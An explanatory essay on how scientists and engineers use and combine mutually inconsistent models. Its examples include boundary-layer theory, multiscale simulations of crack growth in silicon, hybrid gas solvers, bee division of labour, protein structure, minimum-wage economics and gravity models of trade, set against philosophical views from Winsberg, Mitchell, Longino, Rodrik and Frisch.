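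Some researchers combine several closures and vary the mixture from place to place. *Efficient and Accurate Surrogate Modeling of Turbulent Flows via Space-Dependent Aggregation* (2026) combined four closures whose predictions differed significantly. Only the k–ω closure predicted that the separated flow would rejoin the wall close to where a full solution of the Navier–Stokes equations placed it. Without that full solution, an engineer would not have known which closure to trust. A learned mixture has the same problem, because the program has to learn from reliable results for similar flows.

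*Assisted Turbulence Modeling via Data Assimilation and Machine Learning for Turbomachinery Flows* (2026) describes a program trained to choose among combinations of three corrections for the flow through compressors. So far the choice depends only on the compressor's shape, so it stays the same when the compressor runs under different conditions. The paper concedes that a simple formula could have made the same choice. The plan is to add the local speed, pressure and temperature of the air as inputs.

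Language models can now set up whole fluid simulations, including choosing the equations. Researchers have mostly guided that choice by writing engineers' rules into the models' instructions. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) told its agents to prefer the simplest solver that matches the physics and to start from a tutorial case. *IteraSim RAG* (2026) gives every agent fixed decision trees for choosing the solver and guidance on turbulence closures, and has the agents treat this material as authoritative. It includes the material because an assistant that relies only on looking things up is unreliable when its library has little on a subject.

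## How are incompatible models joined in one calculation?

When different parts of a system need different models, an engineer uses several in the same calculation and adds rules for the places where they meet.

### Prandtl's boundary layer

In the eighteenth century Jean le Rond d'Alembert showed that a body moving steadily through a frictionless fluid should feel no drag, because the fluid pushes forward on the back of the body exactly as hard as it pushes backward on the front. Real bodies do feel drag, which was puzzling because air and water have so little friction that ignoring it should make little difference.

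Prandtl (1904), in *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity*, assumed that the fluid touching a solid surface sticks to it, while fluid a short distance away moves at its normal speed. In the thin layer between, now called the boundary layer, the speed changes so steeply that even a tiny viscosity produces noticeable friction. Outside the layer, he treated the fluid as frictionless.

The two models contradict each other at the wall, where a frictionless fluid slides and a viscous one sticks. John Anderson, a historian of aerodynamics, describes in Physics Today (2005) how engineers join them:

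1. Solve the frictionless equations for the flow around the body, as if there were no layer. This gives the speed and pressure along the surface.
2. Use that speed and pressure as the conditions at the outer edge of the layer, and solve a simplified form of the Navier–Stokes equations inside it. One can do this step by step, starting where the flow meets the body and working downstream, whereas the full equations require solving the whole flow at once.
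3. Calculate the friction from how steeply the speed rises at the wall.

One case is simple enough to solve exactly. Air blows at speed U along a flat porous plate, and a pump draws a little of it through the plate at speed V. Well away from the front edge, the Navier–Stokes equations give the speed at height y as

u = U(1 − e^(−Vy/ν))

where ν is the viscosity divided by the density, about 0.000015 square metres per second for air. If U is 10 metres per second and V is 1 centimetre per second, the air is still at the wall, reaches 63 percent of full speed at 1.5 millimetres and 99 percent at 7 millimetres. The frictionless equations give 10 metres per second at every height.

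The friction on each square metre of plate is the viscosity times the slope of this curve at the wall. This works out to ρUV, or 0.12 newtons, which doesn't depend on the viscosity. If air were a million times less viscous, the layer would be a million times thinner and the slope a million times steeper, so the friction would be the same. But if the viscosity is exactly zero, the friction is zero. Without suction, the friction falls with the viscosity, though only as its square root while the layer stays laminar.

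Most of the drag on a blunt body comes from pressure, and the boundary layer explains this too. Fluid flowing round to the back of a cylinder moves into rising pressure. The fluid in the boundary layer has lost too much energy to friction to keep moving against that pressure, so it leaves the surface, and the pressure in the wake is then too low to balance the pressure on the front. Prandtl tested this by cutting a slot in a cylinder and sucking the layer away on one side. The water on that side then followed the surface as far as the slot, although very little of it went in.

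This way of joining the models works only under certain conditions. Anderson points out that the boundary layer is usually too thin to affect the outer flow, but that it changes the outer flow greatly once it separates from the surface. Calculating the outer flow first, without the layer, then gives the wrong pressure, and engineers have to solve for both regions together.

### A crack in silicon

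Simulations of cracks join models that differ much more than Prandtl's two, which both approximate the same equations. Bonds break at the tip of a crack, but the stress that breaks them comes from material far away. Continuum elasticity, which treats a solid as continuous stretchable matter, takes little computing but has no atoms, so it does not describe how the material breaks. A classical model treats atoms as particles that obey a fitted force law, which may be unreliable when bonds break. A quantum model includes the electrons that form the bonds, but takes far more computing.

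Abraham, Broughton and colleagues used all of these at once on a slab of silicon in *Spanning the continuum to quantum length scales in a dynamic simulation* (1998).

| Region | Model | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Crack tip | Simplified quantum mechanics | About 280 atoms |
| Around the crack | Classical atoms | 1,032,192 atoms |
| Far from the crack | Continuum elasticity | Two grids of 258,048 points |

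Even on eight processors, the 280 quantum atoms took 1.5 seconds per step, nearly as long as the million classical atoms. The program moved the quantum region every ten steps to keep it at the tip.

The team called the rules at the borders "handshaking". At the border between the continuum and the classical atoms, they shrank the grid spacing until each grid point sat at an atom's position. For every interaction that crossed the border, they averaged the two models' energies. If the elastic formula gives a stretched link an energy of 1.00 and the force law gives 1.04, the link gets 1.02.

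A silicon atom forms four bonds, so cutting out a group of atoms for the quantum calculation leaves broken bonds around its edge. Left alone, these would behave like the broken bonds on a bare surface. The team capped each one with a fictitious atom that forms only one bond, which they named a "silogen" in a companion article, *Spanning the Length Scales in Dynamic Simulation* (1998). Each silogen sits exactly on top of a classical silicon atom and moves with it, so the motion of the surrounding atoms affects the quantum region.

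The program adds the energies of the regions and borders in one formula for the whole slab and calculates every force from it. Total energy therefore stays constant, except when the quantum region moves, and this keeps the calculation stable. The team also gave all the models the same stiffness for small deformations. If one side of a border were twice as stiff as the other, about 3 percent of the energy of a wave hitting it head-on would reflect from a boundary that does not exist in the real slab. Abraham and colleagues saw no such reflections at the edge of the continuum.

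Only one of the slab's two crack tips had a quantum region, but both reached 2,770 metres per second and moved almost identically. The team thought this showed that the method for joining the quantum region to the rest of the slab was reliable.

Bernstein (2004), a member of the team, later gave a much less favourable verdict in *Multiscale Simulations of Fracture in Silicon*, reporting that the simulated cracks were blunt and surrounded by voids. Driving them took between 8 and 130 joules per square metre, depending partly on what counts as a moving crack, while careful experiments gave about 2.5. The borders had worked in the sense that the simulations ran stably for a long time, but neither the classical force law nor the team's shortcut for speeding up the quantum calculation was accurate enough. The quantum region had hardly changed the results, so the agreement between the two tips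 was weak evidence.

Bernstein's newer method used a better quantum calculation for 1,000 to 2,000 atoms, surrounded by about 50,000 classical ones, and dropped the continuum. If each femtosecond step takes 100 seconds to compute, a week of computing covers 6 picoseconds. Sound travels only 24 nanometres in that time, and classical atoms can easily fill a region of that size.

In the new simulation the crack was clean, and driving it took almost exactly the theoretical minimum energy, which is the energy of the two new surfaces. But the two models now calculated their forces separately, so the slab no longer had a well-defined total energy, and Bernstein had to use trial runs to check that the simulation was stable. The crack moved at about 2.5 kilometres per second, much as it had in the earlier simulation, so its speed had never been a good test.

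### Winsberg's argument

In *Handshaking Your Way to the Top* (2006), the philosopher Eric Winsberg used the 1998 simulation to question some common views about how theories relate to one another and to their models. In logic, a model of a theory is a structure in which the theory's laws are true, so inconsistent laws have no model. Yet the team built one simulation from theories that disagree about whether silicon is continuous or made of atoms, and the rules joining them come from none of those theories. On Winsberg's view, modellers find such rules largely by seeing what works, and theories need not be consistent to be useful together. He later described silogens as fictions, which represent nothing in the slab but make the whole calculation more reliable.

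Bernstein's results weaken the example, because a simulation that overstates the energy of fracture at least threefold is a doubtful success. But they support the argument, because the newer method also joins quantum and classical mechanics and agrees with experiment, even though it has no single formula for the energy.

A critic could reply that the calculation contains no contradiction. At any moment the program assigns each atom its own rule, so the equations are consistent and explosion cannot start. The contradiction appears only if someone applies each theory to the whole slab. This objection seems right, but it explains Winsberg's observation more than it refutes it. The program passes positions and forces across the borders, but not the assumption that matter is continuous. Some logicians have formally modelled this kind of restricted exchange.

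Bursten (2016), in *Multiscale Modeling in Nanoscience*, accepts that the models in a simulation like this are not related as parts to wholes, but objects that Winsberg treats all handshakes alike. She distinguishes two modes of handshake and argues that the dominant physics at each scale limits how modellers can combine the models. The borders in the silicon slab differ in this way. Averaging works far from the crack because both models describe the same gentle stretching there. It would not work at the quantum border, because the classical model has no electrons to average with. If Bursten is right, the handshake rules contain more physics than Winsberg's description suggests.

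### Gas solvers that switch models

A spacecraft entering the atmosphere has dense gas in front of it and thin gas in its wake. Engineers can simulate a sample of the molecules everywhere, but the cells of the simulation must be about as small as the mean free path. If the gas is ten times denser, its mean free path is ten times shorter, so the simulation needs 1,000 times as many cells and ten times as many time steps. A hybrid solver reduces this computation by simulating molecules only where the gas is locally rarefied and solving the Navier–Stokes equations elsewhere (Deschenes and Boyd, 2011).

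The solver decides where to switch by calculating a local Knudsen number, defined in *Accuracy and Performance Evaluation of Low Density Internal and External Flow Predictions* (2024) as

λ|∇Q|/Q

where Q is the density, speed or temperature. This is the fraction by which Q changes over one mean free path λ. Suppose the gas is at 300 kelvin with a mean free path of 1 millimetre. If the temperature changes by 10 kelvin per centimetre, the number is 0.003. If it jumps by 200 kelvin within a millimetre, as it might in a shock wave, the number is 0.67.

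The simplest method solves the Navier–Stokes equations everywhere, then uses particles to recompute the regions where the largest of these numbers is too high. *An improved numerical simulation methodology for nanoparticle injection through aerodynamic lens systems* (2025) uses particles above 0.05. Information passes only from the continuum to the particles, which is reasonable if the gas flows into the thin region faster than sound. Other solvers pass information in both directions.

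According to the same paper, the one-way hybrid was faster and more accurate than a pure particle simulation in an earlier test on a nozzle. A hybrid can be more accurate because particle simulations of dense gas often use too few particles or cells that are too large. One two-way method has run more than three times as fast as a pure particle simulation for transitional flows, and more than 13 times as fast for nearly continuous ones.

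The criterion is less reliable than these figures suggest. Boyd (2002) compared continuum and particle simulations of very fast flows and proposed a modified criterion, which predicted the failure of the Navier–Stokes equations accurately for a sharp cone but only fairly well for a more complicated shape. Near a wall the speed approaches zero, so dividing by it makes the local Knudsen number very large even where the gas is close to equilibrium. In a simulation of nitrogen flowing past a wedge, this wrongly assigned most of the boundary layer to the particle method, so the researchers proposed a criterion based on pressure, which hardly changes across the layer.

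*A hybrid numerical algorithm based on the stochastic particle Shakhov and DSMC* (2025) concludes that all these criteria are at least partly empirical and none is universal. It also describes random noise as a persistent problem. The density in a cell with 100 simulated molecules fluctuates by about 10 percent, and the solver must average 10,000 independent samples to reduce this to 0.1 percent before passing the density to the continuum equations.

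### Theory façades

The philosopher Mark Wilson uses the term theory façade for a set of local descriptions joined at their edges so that they look like one theory. His example is classical mechanics. Students learn it as a single subject, but it describes matter variously as point masses, which have no size; rigid bodies, which have size but never bend; and flexible continua, which bend.

People switch between these descriptions when they calculate billiard ball collisions. If one ball hits another head-on, treating both as points is enough to find their speeds afterwards. If it hits off-centre by half a ball's width, the other ball leaves at 30 degrees to the first ball's original path. Calculating that angle requires the size of the balls, so people model them as rigid spheres.

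Treating balls as rigid doesn't determine what happens when one moving at 3 metres per second hits a row of two identical balls that are touching. Conservation of momentum and energy gives only two conditions on three unknown speeds. Both conditions hold if the first ball stops and the last leaves at 3 metres per second, but also if the first bounces back at 1 and the others leave together at 2. In reality the last ball takes nearly all the motion. To calculate this, one has to treat the balls as flexible and work out how each squeezes the next. The squeezing lasts less than a thousandth of a second, after which the calculation can treat the balls as rigid again.

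Stiffening all the balls equally shortens the squeeze but doesn't change their final speeds. Those speeds therefore depend on the balls having some flexibility, however little, just as the drag on the porous plate depends on the fluid having some viscosity.

Wilson thinks the joins in a façade contain real knowledge, and the row of balls is a good reason to agree. Someone who knows the three descriptions but not when to change between them cannot predict what the balls will do. They also need to know that only the final speeds must be passed back to the rigid description. This is a fact about billiard balls that neither of the two descriptions being joined contains on its own.

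### Are the joins arbitrary?

A sceptic could call the rules at the borders ad hoc. Abraham and colleagues could have weighted the two energies 30 to 70 instead of equally and still conserved energy, and an engineer could switch to particles at 0.02 instead of 0.05. Eisenberg's warning that results depend on how people resolve an inconsistency applies here. He adds that authors often mention their choice only "sotto voce", and that science then "will not converge".

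The best reply is to measure how much the choice matters. For the air above the porous plate, suppose an engineer uses the viscous formula up to some height and the frictionless speed above it. The speed then jumps at the border by an amount that she can calculate:

| Height of the border | Jump in speed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 37% |
| 4.5 mm | 5% |
| 7.5 mm | 0.7% |
| 10.5 mm | 0.09% |

If she can accept an error of 1 percent, she can place the border at any height above 7 millimetres. Two engineers who choose different heights above that will get nearly the same answer, so Eisenberg's worry does not apply here.

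Hybrid gas solvers allow a rougher version of this. In the Chapman–Enskog expansion, the ratio of the first effects that the Navier–Stokes equations leave out to the friction they include is about the Knudsen number. A threshold of 0.05 therefore means an error in the friction of very roughly 5 percent. Since particles are also accurate where the Navier–Stokes equations are, an engineer can enlarge the particle region by lowering the threshold and see whether the drag changes. Engineers who verify software want something stricter, a guarantee about what each component passes to the others.

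The silicon simulations have no such expansion linking the force law to the quantum model. Researchers can enlarge the quantum region and check that the crack behaves the same, but this tests only the border between the regions. In a 1998 simulation, stress waves crossed from the atomic region into the continuum without visible reflection, but the calculated energy needed to drive the crack was badly wrong. The error became clear only when the team compared that energy with experiments.

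Eisenberg's objection is strongest where there is no range in which both models apply, as with the laminar and turbulent friction laws for a pipe. No calculation with those two laws can show where to switch from one to the other.

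## How do biologists and economists work with rival models?

In a bee colony or a labour market, several causes act on the same individuals at the same time, so researchers can't use different models for different regions, as a fluid engineer can with one model next to a surface and another further out. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argues that biologists should combine partial models of the separate causes. The economist Dani Rodrik mostly describes how economists choose a single model for each case.

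### Who does which job in a beehive

In a honeybee colony, some workers feed larvae, some remove dead bees and some collect nectar, although no bee assigns the jobs. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* describes how simple feedback can produce such a division of labour if each insect responds only when a stimulus passes a threshold.

Suppose ten bees have thresholds of 1 to 10 for the smell of dead bees. The smell grows by 3 units an hour, and each bee removing corpses reduces it by 1 an hour. It will rise to just above 3, where the three most sensitive bees keep it steady and the other seven never join in. If a bird eats those three, the smell rises to just above 6 and the next three take over. But if all ten bees had a threshold of 5, they would all start and stop together, and none would specialise.

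Biologists have several models of how workers come to do different jobs:

- **Inheritance.** A honeybee queen mates with a dozen or so males, so her workers have different fathers and inherit different thresholds.
- **Learning.** Bees start out alike, but doing a job lowers a bee's threshold for it, so whoever happens to start keeps going.
- **Position.** Bees never differ in their thresholds, and each does whatever work is nearest. Young bees emerge in the middle of the nest, where the larvae are, and drift outwards as they age.

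These models would be inconsistent if each were a complete account of the same colony, because thresholds differ from birth in one and start out equal in another. But Mitchell's *Why integrative pluralism?* treats models of single causes as valuable but partial. On this reading, the inheritance model gives only the contribution of inheritance, just as a calculation can give gravity's contribution to a sledge's motion without assuming that the hill has no friction.

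Integrative pluralism is Mitchell's view that scientists should combine such partial models case by case to explain a particular phenomenon. Suppose one bee inherits a threshold of 4 and her half-sister a threshold of 5, and the smell stays at 4.5. A bee's threshold falls by 0.1 for each hour she removes corpses and rises by 0.1 for each hour she doesn't. After ten hours the thresholds are 3 and 6, so the gap grows from 1 to 3. Nobody could get this by adding up the two models' results, because inheritance determines which bee specialises and learning then widens the difference.

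The combination also has to vary between colonies. If a queen has mated only once, her workers are genetically more alike, so inheritance explains less and learning or position has to explain more.

In *Self-organization and the evolution of division of labor*, Page and Mitchell (1998) argued that major features of the division of labour may organise themselves in this way. If so, natural selection didn't have to produce the division directly. They suggest that knowing how it arises helps biologists work out which features selection could have acted on. But the threshold model does not explain why evolution has kept workers who take on jobs that are dangerous or otherwise harm their own chances of reproducing. Explaining that requires a model of how such workers benefit their relatives or their colony.

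Thresholds also leave out part of the mechanism, as Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*. This fits Mitchell's claim that models of single causes are partial, but it also means that biologists can combine several such models and still miss something.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still need to work out what integration means in practice and when it succeeds. Integration is fairly easy in the beehive because each cause changes either a bee's thresholds or the stimuli she meets, so one simulation can include them all.

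### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. X-ray crystallographers grow a crystal of the protein, usually cool it to about −170 °C, and work out where the atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Researchers who use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) usually keep the protein dissolved and measure which of its hydrogen atoms are within about half a nanometre of each other. They then calculate a set of shapes, often around 20, that fit these measurements.

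Models of the same protein can differ, especially in flexible parts that a crystal holds still. For example, the crystal structure of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, has no opening wide enough for oxygen to reach the iron atom that binds it. Oxygen gets in anyway, so the protein must open briefly as it moves. Biologists therefore need the crystal structure to see where the oxygen ends up and evidence about motion to explain how it gets there.

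Scientists had long thought that a protein's amino acid sequence alone determines its structure, so they should be able to calculate the structure from the forces between atoms. Mitchell and Gronenborn (2017), in *After Fifty Years, Why Are Protein X-ray Crystallographers Still in Business?*, pointed out that such calculations had worked only for small proteins. They argued that the various methods and models of protein structure are an example of integrative pluralism.

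One objection is that the models may not be rivals. A protein in a frozen crystal and the same protein in warm water are in different conditions, and there may be only one correct model for each. Saying that every model is right in its own context could also lead biologists to excuse an error in one of them.

Protein structure prediction has improved greatly since 2017. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as experiments could determine them. By 2022 its makers had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs.

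These programs, however, learned from well over 100,000 known structures, most of them found by crystallographers, rather than calculating structures from the forces between atoms. AlphaFold 2 also relies heavily on comparing a protein's sequence with those of its relatives. Crystallographers in turn use the predictions, because X-ray detectors record how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and a good guess at the structure can supply the missing information.

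The methods now depend on each other even more than they did in 2017, which supports the integrative part of Mitchell and Gronenborn's view. The pluralist part is less clear, because crystallographers who start from a prediction and correct it against their data end up with one model. Pluralism is more plausible for proteins that switch between shapes, where AlphaFold 2 typically predicts only one of those shapes.

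### Longino's objection

The philosopher Helen Longino thinks some approaches cannot be combined because they divide up the possible causes differently. Her 2013 book *Studying Human Behavior* examines research on aggression and sexuality by geneticists, neuroscientists and researchers who study social environments.

Twin studies, for example, estimate how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic differences by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. If scores for aggression have a correlation of 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, the usual formula attributes twice the difference between the correlations, or 0.4 of the variation, to genes. It attributes 0.2 to the environment that twins share and the remaining 0.4 to everything that differs between them, including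 measurement error.

Another researcher might study harsh parenting. Some parents are harsh to all their children, which the twin study counts as shared environment. Others are harsh to only one twin, perhaps after an illness, which counts as environment that differs. Others react harshly to a child who was born irritable, and because identical twins are similarly irritable, the study counts part of this effect as genetic. The second researcher treats harsh parenting as one cause, but the twin study divides its effect among all three of its categories. If the parenting study finds that harshness explains 0.3 of the variation, nobody can add this to the 0.4 for genes, because the two figures overlap by an unknown amount.

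According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Longino concludes that features of the world such as its complexity make inconsistent approaches permanent, so we should not expect to choose between them or integrate them. Other philosophers think different approaches persist in biology because researchers have different interests, not because they have conflicting beliefs about the world.

One could reply to Longino that researchers already measure both genes and parenting in the same families, which can show how much the two figures overlap. But each of these new studies has its own categories and has to leave out other causes, such as schools or friends. Longino is right that nobody can combine the published results of the two separate studies as they stand, but it is harder to show that no future study could replace both.

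### Rodrik's library of models

Economists also have many conflicting models. Eugene Fama and Robert Shiller, who disagree about whether share prices are rational, shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2013. Derman defends this by comparing their models to the shell and liquid-drop models of the nucleus, which both earned Nobel Prizes and each explain only some things.

Rodrik goes further in his 2015 book *Economics Rules*, arguing that having many models is a strength. According to Veit's *Model Pluralism* (2019), Rodrik compares each model to a partial map and thinks economics advances by adding to its library of models and getting better at matching them to the world. In *Second thoughts on economics rules*, Rodrik says economists rarely discard a model, because one that works badly here and now may be useful later or elsewhere. For example, economists kept the model of perfect competition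 after developing models of monopoly, which let them analyse more kinds of markets.

A library is only useful if people can find the right book. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018), in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, reconstruct Rodrik's procedure in three steps:

1. Collect the plausible models that could answer the question.
2. Find each model's critical assumptions. An assumption is critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the answer.
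3. Check the models against evidence. One can check whether the critical assumptions roughly hold, whether the mechanism is operating, whether the main predictions come true, and whether the model's side implications do too.

Which assumptions are critical depends on the question. A tax on cigarettes raises their price whether there are five tobacco firms or fifty, so someone who only wants to know whether the price will rise can ignore the number of firms. But the number of producers matters for a legal cap on the price of oil, as a Cato Institute review of Rodrik's book explains. A cap causes a shortage if many producers compete, but if a few producers are holding back oil to keep the price up, a cap that isn't too low leads them to sell more.

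### Does a minimum wage destroy jobs?

Suppose a factory employs 60 people at $11 an hour. In the competitive model, the factory can hire as many people as it likes at $11, and nobody will work there for less. It stops at 60 because a 61st worker would add only $10.80 an hour to its revenue. If the government sets a minimum wage of $13, some workers now cost more than they bring in, so the factory cuts jobs.

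In the single-employer model, which economists call monopsony, the factory is the only large employer in town. It has to raise its wage by 10 cents an hour to attract each additional worker, and it must pay everyone the same. Hiring a 61st worker costs $11.10 for the new worker plus 10 cents for each of the other 60, or $17.10 an hour, so the factory won't hire someone who would add $16.80. Under a $13 minimum wage, everyone already earns $13, so the 61st worker costs only $13 and the factory hires more people.

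The table assumes that in both models each additional worker adds 20 cents an hour less than the previous one.

| Minimum wage | Jobs, competitive model | Jobs, single-employer model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| $12 | 55 | 70 |
| $13 | 50 | 80 |
| $15 | 40 | 70 |
| $17 | 30 | 60 |
| $19 | 20 | 50 |

The models describe the factory today in the same way but predict different effects from a $13 minimum wage. Even the single-employer model predicts job losses if the minimum wage is above $17.

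The critical assumption is how much power the employer has over wages. Economists can test it by measuring how many workers leave when a firm cuts its pay. In the competitive model, everyone would leave this factory after a $1 cut, while in the single-employer model ten of the 60 would. They can also check how many other employers are nearby and how easily new ones can start up.

Rodrik (2014), in *What Kind of (Social) Science Is Economics?*, suggests checking a model's side implications, such as whether firms pass on cost increases in full. Prices were important evidence in a famous study of minimum wages. After New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in 1992, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with others across the border in Pennsylvania. Employment in New Jersey did not fall relative to Pennsylvania, which is evidence against the competitive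 model. But meal prices rose, whereas the simple single-employer model predicts that restaurants with more staff will sell more meals at lower prices. Card and Krueger concluded that neither model explained their findings well. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records to dispute the employment result.

A more direct test is whether employer power changes the effect of the minimum wage on employment. José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and colleagues studied a low-wage part of American retail and found that raising the minimum wage reduced employment where many employers competed for workers. The effect shrank and even seemed to become positive where a few employers dominated. Rodrik's approach would lead us to expect this pattern, with each model roughly right in its own kind of market.

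### Is the choice disciplined enough?

Simon Wren-Lewis, in the Mainly Macro post *Economics Rules by Dani Rodrik* (2016), found Rodrik's advice on choosing models familiar and sensible but vague. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni, who are sympathetic to Rodrik, point out that he wants the candidate models to be plausible, reasonable and intuitive but doesn't define these words, so there is no clear limit on how many models qualify. His second step is meant to filter the candidates, but they note that it removes none if every assumption of every model turns out to be critical.

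The third step can fail because evidence is scarce or because it requires too many tests. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni calculate the number of tests by multiplying the number of models by the critical assumptions in each and the pieces of evidence, so ten models with four critical assumptions each and five pieces of evidence would need 200 tests. One of Rodrik's own decision trees has 24 possible distinctions, which they think may be close to the practical limit.

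*Model diversity and the embarrassment of riches* (Veit, 2021) calls this a potentially damning problem for Rodrik's idea that economics progresses by adding models. It also leaves room for bias, because economists can favor the competitive model if they dislike minimum wages and the single-employer model if they like them. The Cato Institute's reviewer recalls a professor's remark that good economists, like good lawyers, can argue both sides.

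Rodrik accepts that his procedure may leave too many models, and says this is why he called the choice a craft. He also says that models at least let economists agree on what they are disagreeing about. In the minimum-wage case, for example, two economists with opposite politics can agree to look at how many workers leave after a pay cut. But this agreement doesn't guarantee that they will choose a good model. Rodrik complains that before the financial crisis of 2008 economists relied too heavily on models of efficient markets, although the library already contained models of bubbles. An engineer with a regime map, by contrast, can at least look up a boundary that other people have measured.

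Rodrik doesn't always want a single model either. He distinguishes "what if" questions, such as what a minimum wage would do, from "why" questions, such as why inequality rose in the United States after the 1970s. He thinks no single model can explain that rise, and that a reasonably complete account needs models of trade, technology and institutions. This is close to Mitchell's procedure for a bee colony, so Rodrik and Mitchell differ partly because they are asking different questions. Rodrik says he is conflicted about how many models to combine, since adding ever more would defeat the purpose of having simple ones, and he recommends using as few as possible.

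### Conflicting models that share an equation

When scientists choose between models or combine them, they use each model for a different purpose. Lisciandra and Korbmacher point out that scientists sometimes use conflicting models for the same purpose, and they study an example from international trade.

Besides the models of Ricardo and of Heckscher and Ohlin, economists use models of specialisation, in which countries trade because goods are cheaper to make in large quantities. Even identical countries gain from trade in these models, whereas in Ricardo's they have no reason to trade, because doubling the labour only doubles the output. The two kinds of model are conceptually inconsistent because trade arises from a different mechanism in each.

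In 1962 Jan Tinbergen applied a simple "gravity" equation to trade, in which the trade between two countries is proportional to the product of the sizes of their economies and falls with the distance between them. It fitted the data well, but economists distrusted it because they had no theory behind it. They have since derived versions of it from all the main trade theories. The modern version is

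X = (Y₁Y₂/Y) × (t/(R₁R₂))^(−k)

where X is the trade from country 1 to country 2, Y₁ and Y₂ are the sizes of their economies, Y is the size of the world economy and t is the cost of trading between them. R₁ and R₂ measure how costly it is for each country to trade in general. They matter because two remote countries such as Australia and New Zealand have few cheap alternatives to trading with each other.

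James Anderson and Eric van Wincoop derived this equation in 2003 from a model of specialisation. They used it to explain why American states and Canadian provinces trade much less with each other than the simple equation predicts, and estimated that national borders reduce trade by about 20 to 50 percent. Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum's Ricardian model gives an equation of the same form.

Only the meaning of k differs. Suppose k is 4 and the cost of trading between two countries rises by 10 percent while everything else stays the same. In both models, trade between them falls by 32 percent, because 1.1⁻⁴ is 0.68. In Anderson and van Wincoop's model, this happens because buyers switch to different goods from other countries. In Eaton and Kortum's, buyers get some of the same goods from other countries, which have become the cheapest suppliers.

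Costas Arkolakis and colleagues showed in 2012 that, under certain assumptions, such models also imply the same total gains from trade. These gains depend only on k and the share of a country's spending that goes to its own goods. If that share is 80 percent and k is 4, closing the borders would reduce the country's real income by 1 − 0.8^(1/4), or 5.4 percent, whichever model is right.

Lisciandra and Korbmacher conclude that inconsistent models can jointly provide an explanation through a structure they share, even when that structure is not the core mechanism of any of them. They do not claim that the models' agreement confirms it. This structure explains why a border has such a large effect on trade, and someone who only wants to know the total gains from trade can use the result without choosing a model. A sceptic could still say that the shared structure is too limited to be an explanation,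 since the models disagree about why trade falls when costs rise.

The shared equation also makes it harder to choose between the models. Alan Deardorff, who derived a gravity equation from Heckscher and Ohlin's assumptions, pointed out that so many theories imply the equation that its success is suspect as a test of any one of them. An economist who follows Rodrik's steps therefore has to look at predictions on which the models differ, such as who gains from trade. In Ricardo's model everyone in a country benefits, whereas in Heckscher and Ohlin's, trade lowers wages in a country with a lot of capital and few workers, even though the country as a whole gains.

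## Do the models really contradict each other?

The trade models of Ricardo and of Anderson and van Wincoop predict the same fall in trade when costs rise, but explain it differently. An economist who uses them only to predict the fall faces no contradiction. Several philosophers think the contradiction between many inconsistent models similarly disappears once we say exactly what their users are claiming, though these philosophers disagree about what those claims are.

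### Margins of error

On the simplest view, someone who uses a model claims only that, in the model's regime, certain quantities lie within some margin of its predictions. Suppose one model predicts a value of 100 and another predicts 108. If both margins are 5, the ranges are 95 to 105 and 103 to 113, and both models are right if the value is 104. If both margins are 3, the ranges are 97 to 103 and 105 to 111, so at least one model is wrong.

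This resolves the apparent contradiction between the builder and the navigator. The builder claims that the ground drops less than a centimetre below a plane over 350 metres, and the navigator's sphere implies the same thing. Chakravartty suggests a similar treatment of a person's height, which has no single exact value because the spine compresses and stretches.

A model's margin of error has to be based on its past errors or on what people need the prediction for. Otherwise anyone could make any two models compatible by widening the margins until their predicted ranges overlap, and the models would then predict very little.

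People also use models to explain things. A physicist who claims only that the liquid-drop formula gives the binding energy of lead-208 to within 15 MeV does not contradict the shell model, because she has said nothing about how nucleons move. But if she explains the spin of oxygen-17 by the orbit of its odd neutron, she is assuming that the neutron has something close to an actual orbit, and allowing for error in the energy doesn't remove that assumption.

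### What the user means

Frisch (2014), in *Models and scientific representations or who is afraid of inconsistency?*, argues that inconsistent assumptions are not an insurmountable obstacle once we consider the user's role in both building and applying a model. On this view, the user decides which parts of the model are claims about the system it represents.

Frisch had earlier argued that classical electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and their electric and magnetic fields, is inconsistent. In a particle accelerator, for example, physicists calculate a proton's path using a force law in which a magnetic field bends the path but leaves the proton's energy unchanged. They then use that path to calculate how much energy the proton radiates, which should be zero if its energy is constant. In the Large Hadron Collider, a proton with 7 trillion electronvolts of energy loses about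 7,000 per lap, or one part in a billion. Physicists who use the force law there aren't claiming that the loss is exactly zero. Electrons in the previous machine in the same tunnel lost about 3 percent per lap, which was too much to ignore.

Pincock (2014) discusses models of ocean waves, which often take the depth of the ocean to infinity. He argues that this is a mathematical step and doesn't require anyone to believe that the ocean is infinitely deep. The full formula for the speed of a wave of length L in water of depth d is

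speed² = (gL/2π) × tanh(2πd/L)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If d is infinite, the last factor is 1, and a wave 100 metres long travels at 12.5 metres per second. For tsunamis, modellers make the opposite assumption, that the ocean is very shallow compared with the wave, and the formula becomes speed² = gd. A tsunami with crests 200 kilometres apart, in an ocean 4 kilometres deep, then travels at about 198 metres per second.

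Taken literally, the two models assign very different depths to the same ocean. But the first is accurate to about 0.2 percent when the water is deeper than half a wavelength, and the second to about 2 percent when it is shallower than a twentieth of a wavelength. These weaker claims about accuracy are both true of the ocean, and both predictions still follow from them.

A good test of whether a user may disown an assumption is whether she can replace it with something weaker and keep the prediction. The assumption of infinite depth passes this test. *Inconsistency and scientific realism* (Saatsi 2014) takes a related approach to internally inconsistent models and explains their success by their content.

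Without such a test, a user could wait until an assumption causes trouble and then say she never meant it. Eisenberg's warning about choices people make without noticing applies here too. Frisch's view works only if users know which parts of a model they mean and tell each other.

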